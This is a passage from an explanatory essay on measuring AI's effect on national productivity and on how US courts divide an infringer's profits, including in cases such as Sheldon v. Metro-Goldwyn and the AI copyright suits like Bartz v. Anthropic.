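Some economists estimate AI's effect on productivity from individual tasks. The gain is roughly the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can improve, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI saves 14% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of GDP, national productivity rises by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues cite such a calculation by Acemoglu (2025), who expects US total factor productivity to gain at most 0.66% over ten years. They contrast it with a forecast by Briggs and Kodnani (2023) that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 16% over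 ten years. Total factor productivity and labour productivity are slightly different measures, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will change and by how much. A forecast based on what chatbots could do in 2023 may be far too low for today's agents.

The most direct recent estimates of the effect so far come from surveys of executives. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported an average gain over three years of between 0.24% and 0.29% in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 0.49% in Australia. Executives at American firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported gains of 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector, for 2025 alone. Both surveys ended by January 2026, so they don't cover the more capable agents that companies have adopted since.

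Adding up such answers may not give a national figure. A firm that took customers from a rival will credit AI with higher sales, while the rival may blame the economy for its lost sales and report no effect from AI. The sum then includes the $10 million gain from the earlier example but leaves out the $8 million loss.

### How courts divide profits

Courts sometimes have to decide exactly how much profit came from one cause. In the United States, a copyright owner can claim its own losses and any further profits of the infringer that are "attributable to the infringement". The owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, though courts also expect some link between that revenue and the infringement. The infringer must then prove its costs and how much of the profit came from other causes. If it can't separate those causes from the infringement, it may have to pay the profit from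 both, whereas a researcher with the same problem would report that the effect is uncertain.

Suppose a film that copies a play earns $100 million. The studio proves costs of $70 million and persuades the court that 80% of the remaining $30 million came from the actors, the music and the marketing. The playwright gets $6 million. The US Supreme Court approved a similar division in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn* (1940), where the playwrights received a fifth of the film's net profits.

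This differs from the counterfactual comparison in the rest of this section. If the studio could have made an equally profitable film from another story at the same cost, Fogel's method would attribute none of the profit to copying the play. The court still awards $6 million because it is dividing responsibility for the film's total profit, much as the Shapley value does.

The division is especially difficult when the infringing part is a technology used in making a product. In *Rearden LLC v. The Walt Disney Company* (2024), the owner of a system for capturing actors' facial expressions sought Disney's profits from the 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the owner had no right to have a jury decide that claim. An owner can also prove copying and still get no share of the profits. In *Giron v. Line Financial Health Network*,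 the same court ruled for a photographer on the basic question of whether a company had infringed his photograph of Kurt Cobain, but for the company on actual damages and profits.

The main AI copyright cases have not yet tested these rules. The largest settlement, for $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, followed a threat of statutory damages, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. The law sets a range for these damages per work, so the owners did not need to show what Anthropic earned from any particular book. In April 2026, Dunning and Bepko wrote in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* that dozens of other cases were moving towards decisive rulings, and that the central question was still whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. If it is, there is no infringement and so no profit to divide.

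If a court reaches that stage, it will face the same problem as in the example of the three developers who each released an equivalent model. Removing one book from the millions used in training would hardly change the model, so each owner's book adds almost nothing by itself, even though the model could not exist if all the books were removed. An AI company that is still losing money could also argue that it has no profits to share.
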